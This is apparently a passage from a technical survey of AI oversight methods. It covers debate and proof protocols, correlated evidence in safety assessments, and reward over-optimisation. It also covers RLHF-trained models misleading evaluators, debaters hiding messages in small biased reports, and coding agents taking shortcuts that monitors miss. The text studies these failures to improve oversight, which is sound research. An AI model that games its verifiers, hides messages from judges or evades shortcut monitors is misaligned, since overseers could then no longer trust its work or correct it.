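In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, one model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the *estimator*, doesn't have to find the flaw, and instead estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a human decides the answer. The prover wins points in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover named the right direction, and loses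 points otherwise.

Consider a single round with ten subclaims, one of which is false, though nobody knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true, and the prover gains 0.1. The other time it is false, and the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

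The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw, even though the estimator never found it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can achieve something similar against any dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover.

This protection also makes an honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its subclaims. The argument therefore has to be *stable*, meaning that if every subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must change with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is small.

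For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, *ρ* is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, in which two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Out of 600 studies, 400 would be favourable, and 100 of those would have to be wrong to produce a tie. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being among them, so *ρ* is 1/0.25, or 4.

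The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it might have to defend. If it cannot find an argument that meets both conditions, the protocol may reject a true claim. That is safer than accepting a false one, but it limits what the protocol can be used for.

The theorem may also be hard to apply in practice. It guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the depth of the argument. With a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 if *ρ* is 10, compared with up to 1 for the last round alone. Rewards this small could be hard to distinguish from noise during training. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

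An early version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with a stronger guarantee that does not depend on which side commits to its strategy first.

### Checking a single model without an opponent

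Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They instead use an older idea from cryptography, the *interactive proof*, in which a single untrusted prover answers a verifier's questions. But the prover's result may depend on many human judgements, such as whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable, and the verifier can check only a few of them.

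No protocol can do this for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require *robustness*, meaning that the result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. To support a false result, the prover then has to misreport more than that share, and random checks will probably expose it. If the share is 10%, the chance that *k* random checks all miss the misreported judgements is less than 0.9ᵏ, which falls below 1% after 44 checks, however many judgements there are. The rest of the protocol confirms that the prover's result follows from the judgements it reported.

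People also make mistakes while checking, a related difficulty that Zhang and colleagues study. If one failed check is enough to reject a claim, and a reviewer does each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim survives 44 checks only 64% of the time.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness to human error a natural requirement, since a result is worth little if it depends on nobody ever making a mistake. They suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But the protocol takes human judgement as its standard of correctness, so if most people would approve the same faulty passage, it will confirm the wrong result.

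*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by rewinding the AI model, which a verifier could not do to a person. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. This fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not restore.

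The method was tested on images of handwritten digits. A small classifier guessed the digit from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation to be checked ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether most of its guesses matched a given digit.

| Views in the computation | Classifier calls by the verifier | Verifier's time compared with running the computation |
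|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of calls hardly grew because the robustness stayed the same. Reversing the result would have required changing about 31% of the classifier's answers, and the chance that 77 random checks would all miss the changed answers is less than one in two trillion.

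Guan and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They selected images on which the computation was robust, so the test does not show that robustness is common. A verifier could also have estimated a simple majority without a prover, by looking at about 80 random views. The protocol would be needed for computations that use earlier answers to choose later questions, but the tested computation did not do this. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation, and the protocol does not count the work of saving and restoring a model. The experiment measured how much work checking takes and did not test whether a capable model could find a way to cheat.

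*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses digital signatures instead of requiring a robust computation. If a doctor signs each of her judgements, for instance, the prover cannot invent or alter one. This method also doesn't need an honest opponent, but the verifier has to trust the doctor to sign only genuine judgements and to keep her key secret.

### Steering a judge with true statements

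Even if a protocol always produces the right verdict, a debater can choose which true arguments to use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debater can use this freedom to pursue a separate aim. Suppose a company's accounts are accurate, and two models debate whether they are. The winning model could prove their accuracy using only examples that make one manager look careless. The judge would reach the right verdict from true statements, but would also form an opinion of the manager, whom she was not asked to assess.

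Holland and colleagues analyse a version of debate in which a model reports a long series of probabilities and loses only if its opponent challenges one that is too far from the truth. If the true value is always 50% and the allowed error is two points, the model can safely report 51% every time. One such report reveals almost nothing, but hundreds of small shifts in the same direction can carry a message, and the information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose looking for consistent deviations across several rounds, which gives the judge more work and limits only this strategy. The analysis measures what information the debate contains and does not address whether that information would change anyone's mind.

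There is some evidence that presentation changes people's minds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning, while keeping to the facts of the story. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

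None of the four types of trick had a statistically significant effect alone. The researchers also kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, which may have increased the average effect. However, a model trained to win debates would also learn to keep the tricks that worked. If both sides used such tricks, the effects might partly cancel. The participants read complete speeches. A debater has far fewer chances to mislead a judge who only has to look up a version number, so narrowing the dispute should offer some protection against rhetoric.

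### Correct parts and an overconfident total

A judge can check every part of a case correctly and still misjudge how much the parts prove together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of models is safe. The agents' findings are combined into one estimate of the probability that the next model is pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every finding is correct and no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

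In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that the next model has no hidden objective, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put numbers on this, suppose that the odds of a hidden objective start at 1 to 1 and that each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would have reached the same conclusions about any model. The odds are then

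0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101 to 1,

which is a probability of about 9%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 9%. A reviewer could check every paper and find no mistake, because each one correctly reports what follows if the theory is true. The four lines of argument in Anthropic's risk report raise the same question of whether they would fail together.

Some links between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique. Others may be unknown, because the agents have the same weights and training data and the human reviewers have similar biases. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be linked even if no two are correlated, as in Chen's panels of three. The links can also change suddenly. If many papers rely on something being impossible and a new model learns to do it, all of those papers become unreliable at once.

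Debate is a poor fit for safety assessments because it was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. Safety assessors have to combine uncertain findings and judge how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Experts may disagree about that relevance even when they consider it as a separate question.

An opponent in a debate could still object that all ten papers depend on one theory, and the judge could then account for this. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's probabilities could also reflect it. But at least one of the models has to detect the shared assumption, and two copies of the same model may both miss it.

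To answer the argument, researchers would need to show that some method produces well-calibrated overall estimates when pieces of evidence share errors and the truth is known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects completed after their training data ends, and on forecasts of events that tend to happen together. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. Success in these tests would be encouraging but might not carry over to research that no person can evaluate.

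They also suggest reducing the amount of evidence to be combined. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could check the smaller set more carefully and would have fewer links to consider, but the new studies could still share an assumption. In the example of the ten papers, one more paper that halved the odds without relying on the shared theory would lower the probability from 9% to about 5%, which is lower than any number of papers based on that theory could bring it.

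## What happens when a model is trained against its checkers

Most of the error rates reported so far describe checkers judging models that were not trained to satisfy them. But developers also use a checker's verdicts as the reward in training, which teaches the model to produce more of whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 10 are correct. The verifier accepts those 10, along with 40 wrong answers that share a flaw it misses, so its false positive rate is 4%. The developer then trains the generator to imitate the 50 accepted answers. If the imitation is perfect, 20% of the new answers are correct, 80% have the flaw, and the verifier accepts them all. Its false positive rate is now 100%, although the verifier has not changed.

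Training raised the generator's share of correct answers from 1% to 20%, but judging by the verdicts alone, it would seem to have risen from 5% to 100%. The improvement stops there because the verifier now accepts the generator's correct and flawed answers alike. If the verifier gave scores instead, and scored flawed answers slightly higher than correct ones, further training would drive out the correct answers.

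### When the score rises and quality falls

*Reward over-optimisation* happens when a model trained on a reward model's scores keeps scoring higher while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the gold model's scores for its answers rose at first and later fell.

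One way to optimise is to sample *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the decline is slow. If quality peaked at 100 samples, a developer would have to choose among about five million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such brake, since each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

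Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fit the results with a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in data helps less than the last.

Random errors alone would not normally make quality fall. Gao and colleagues proved that if a score equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing higher scores still raises quality, though by less than the score rises. A fall in quality therefore points to unusually extreme noise or to systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. Averaging several reward models can reduce noise, but it removes a systematic error only if the models don't share it.

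### Combining reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine scores. A developer can take the mean, take the minimum, or take the mean and subtract a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. Here are invented scores from five reward models for three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
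|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 12, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.2 | 1 | −6.5 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 5, 5, 4, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.8 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because one model's error outweighs the other four scores. The minimum and the penalty both prevent this. All three rules favour the third answer because the models do not disagree about it.

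Coste and colleagues also used a gold reward model in place of people, and in some tests flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. When choosing among up to 12,500 answers, their ensembles of five improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the minimum score or penalising disagreement within the ensemble prevented over-optimisation, but using the mean did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

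Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same ratings, producing 25 reward models per size. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But when one was used to select the highest-scoring answer from many candidates, reward models from a different pretraining run scored that answer much lower than those from the same run did.

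Reward models from the same pretraining run start fine-tuning with identical weights. The ratings used in fine-tuning cover ordinary answers, so a reward model's score for a very unusual answer depends heavily on what it inherited from pretraining. Training a generator against one of these reward models pushes it towards unusual answers, and an exploit that works on one reward model is then likely to work on the others. On a summarisation task, a separate evaluator preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble from one pretraining run did, and 90% when an ensemble from five runs did.

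Even an ensemble of checkers from five pretraining runs left some exploits in place. Models trained as assistants wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8% in the rating data. When models were rewarded for the overall quality of their summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When they were rewarded for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

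The two studies differ partly because they defined correctness differently. Coste and colleagues treated the gold model's preferences as the truth, so its unflipped labels could not introduce mistakes into their reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used human ratings, which slightly favoured longer summaries, and training turned this into a large preference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result. As an ensemble of reward models grows, training against it approaches training on the true reward if the members are unbiased, but approaches training on their biased average if they share a bias.

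Shared errors can also hide over-optimisation from whoever measures it. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same ratings. They found more over-optimisation when they used a different language model that had not been trained on those ratings.

### Four verifiers with separate blind regions

If shared errors limit an ensemble, a developer could try to build verifiers that make different errors. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested this in a simulation of a system that trains on replacements for its rejected answers. A cheap model answers each question and a verifier checks the answer. A stronger model replaces any answer that the verifier rejects, and the replacements become training data for the cheap model. The system never corrects wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

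In the simulation, a small model sorted inputs into ten classes. The verifier had a blind region covering 70% of inputs, where it accepted everything. Elsewhere, it compared the model's answer with a strong classifier's. Overall, it accepted 76% of wrong answers. Using four verifiers, each with an independently placed blind region and able to reject an answer on its own, reduced this to 40%.

Rajput and colleagues compare the 40% with 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is how often an input would fall into all four blind regions. But each verifier accepted 76% of wrong answers, not 70%, so four fully independent ones would all accept 0.76⁴, or 33%. The classifier could explain the rest. To reach 76% overall, it must have accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers outside the blind region. If all four verifiers used the same classifier, they would share those mistakes, and the expected rate would be

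0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2 ≈ 0.39.

Separate blind regions would then have given most of the possible benefit, with one shared component causing much of the remaining error.

After eight rounds of training, 25% of the answers the system delivered were wrong with one verifier and 14% with four, which required four times as much checking. Checking a random 40% of items against the truth and training on the mistakes lowered the error rate with one verifier only to 22%. These numbers depend on the invented geometry of the blind regions, so they don't predict what four real verifiers would achieve.

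Rajput and colleagues also ran the training loop with real models on school mathematics. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Training had made the cheap model worse, but no figure computed from the verifier's verdicts showed this.

### Training on human approval

People can also make errors that a model learns to exploit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train a language model to score highly on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted the model's answers to questions it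 got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Reward model trained on human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test.

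Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to replicate the work and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but had almost no way to reward it for being correct.

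Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy did not. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

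The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming result may hold up better, though the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told the replicators that they had deliberately limited the information available to the reward model.

The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from those trained models. But the measurements are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. They are better evidence about tasks where the model can't find the right answer and the overseer can't recognise it, which may be true of some hard-to-supervise tasks. On such tasks, a model can raise its reward only by becoming more convincing.

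### The verification ceiling in code

When a model is trained to write code, automated tests can provide the reward, and a language model often writes both the tests and the solutions. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call the limit that such tests put on the training data the *verification ceiling*. The tests let in some wrong solutions, which lowers the quality of the data, and reject some correct ones, which tend to be for harder problems.

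In one study, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of 70,000 solutions, each chosen in a different way. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's score by three points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed more of the hard problems, which can happen when tests contain mistakes. If each test for a hard problem has a 10% chance of rejecting a correct solution, and the tests are independent, only 66% of correct solutions pass all four. With a 1% chance on easy problems, 96% pass.

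Improving the tests helped more than adding tests. Tests written to cover unusual inputs raised scores by three points, and tests designed to separate competing solutions added one more. Accepting solutions that passed only 70% of these stronger tests helped further, but doing the same with simple tests hurt. Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by three points in C++ and one in Java, but lowered them by one point in Python and slightly in JavaScript.

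Experts who reviewed model-written tests for 300 solutions judged only 21% of the tests both correct and complete. Of the solutions that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. The model-written tests discarded many good solutions, but they were still worth using. When Gureja and colleagues trained one model on passing solutions and another on failing solutions to the same problems, the first scored three points higher.

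### Eight answers and one verifier

Reinforcement learning for mathematics often uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, a verifier marks them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Averaging over a group dilutes individual marking errors only if the errors are independent.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the correlation between verifier errors within 24,998 groups of eight answers by a small Qwen model and found it to be 0.53. At that correlation, the formula for effective votes gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, so eight answers carry as much information about verifier errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was about 0.69 for answers containing square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but near zero for answers that included a unit.

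Suppose the right answer is one half, and the verifier can parse "0.5" but not "1/2". If the model writes all eight answers as fractions, they all score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. If it writes four as fractions and four as decimals, training favours the decimals, and the model learns to use that format rather than to improve its mathematics.

Adding verifiers does not make errors on similar answers independent. Kohli's nine judges made the same mistakes as each other on the same item, and a more varied panel could reduce that overlap. Xin, by contrast, measured one verifier's tendency to repeat a mistake across similar answers. Combining verdicts from a panel would not make the answers less similar, so a panel that misjudged one would tend to misjudge the others. Extra verifiers could still make errors rarer if they read formats that the first one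 can't.

Some of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others, not because of the format, as in Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why programs fail together. Xin did not separate the two causes or train a model to see how much the clustering matters.

Other work that Xin summarises suggests that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Plesner and colleagues found that random error rates of up to 15% in the reward reduced accuracy by less than two points, while Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could make training stall or collapse. In a model by Rad and colleagues, the direction of learning depends on whether the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. In the example that opened this section, the gap between these rates starts at 96 points, and improvement stops when it falls to zero.

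### Coding agents that look up the answer

A coding agent can also pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers often build training tasks from bugs already fixed in public software, so an agent may be able to find the original fix online. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, examined how often agents took such shortcuts. The team had removed later changes from the software's history and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, but agents still retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% overall.

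The team then added a monitor that read each agent's commands, network requests and edits. If these matched a known shortcut, the agent received a penalty. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added them to the list. The table gives averages over three sets of programming tasks. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
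|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Judged by the tests alone, the monitor made the agent worse. Once detected shortcuts count as failures, it made the agent much better.

The fall from 28.6% to 0.6% may overstate the real decline in shortcuts, because the same monitor was used to penalize them and to count them. An agent that learned to take shortcuts the monitor misses would get the same score as one that stopped taking shortcuts. Updating the list makes undetected shortcuts less likely, but measuring how many remain would require inspecting a random sample of the unflagged solutions by other means.

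The same team found a different exploit when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that examined the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote increasingly long code. A judge that operated the page in a browser did not reward length, and models trained with it scored higher on new tasks.

Developers can look for exploits before training begins. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, attacked its own verifiers with submissions designed to pass without doing the work. Its verifier rebuilds each program from source and runs it without access to the expected outputs. When a task is to upgrade a software framework, the verifier gets the version number from the running program, because an agent could edit the number in a settings file without doing the upgrade. Such attacks reveal only the exploits that developers think to try, whereas the Qwen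 team's reviewer could also learn from the ones its agents had found.
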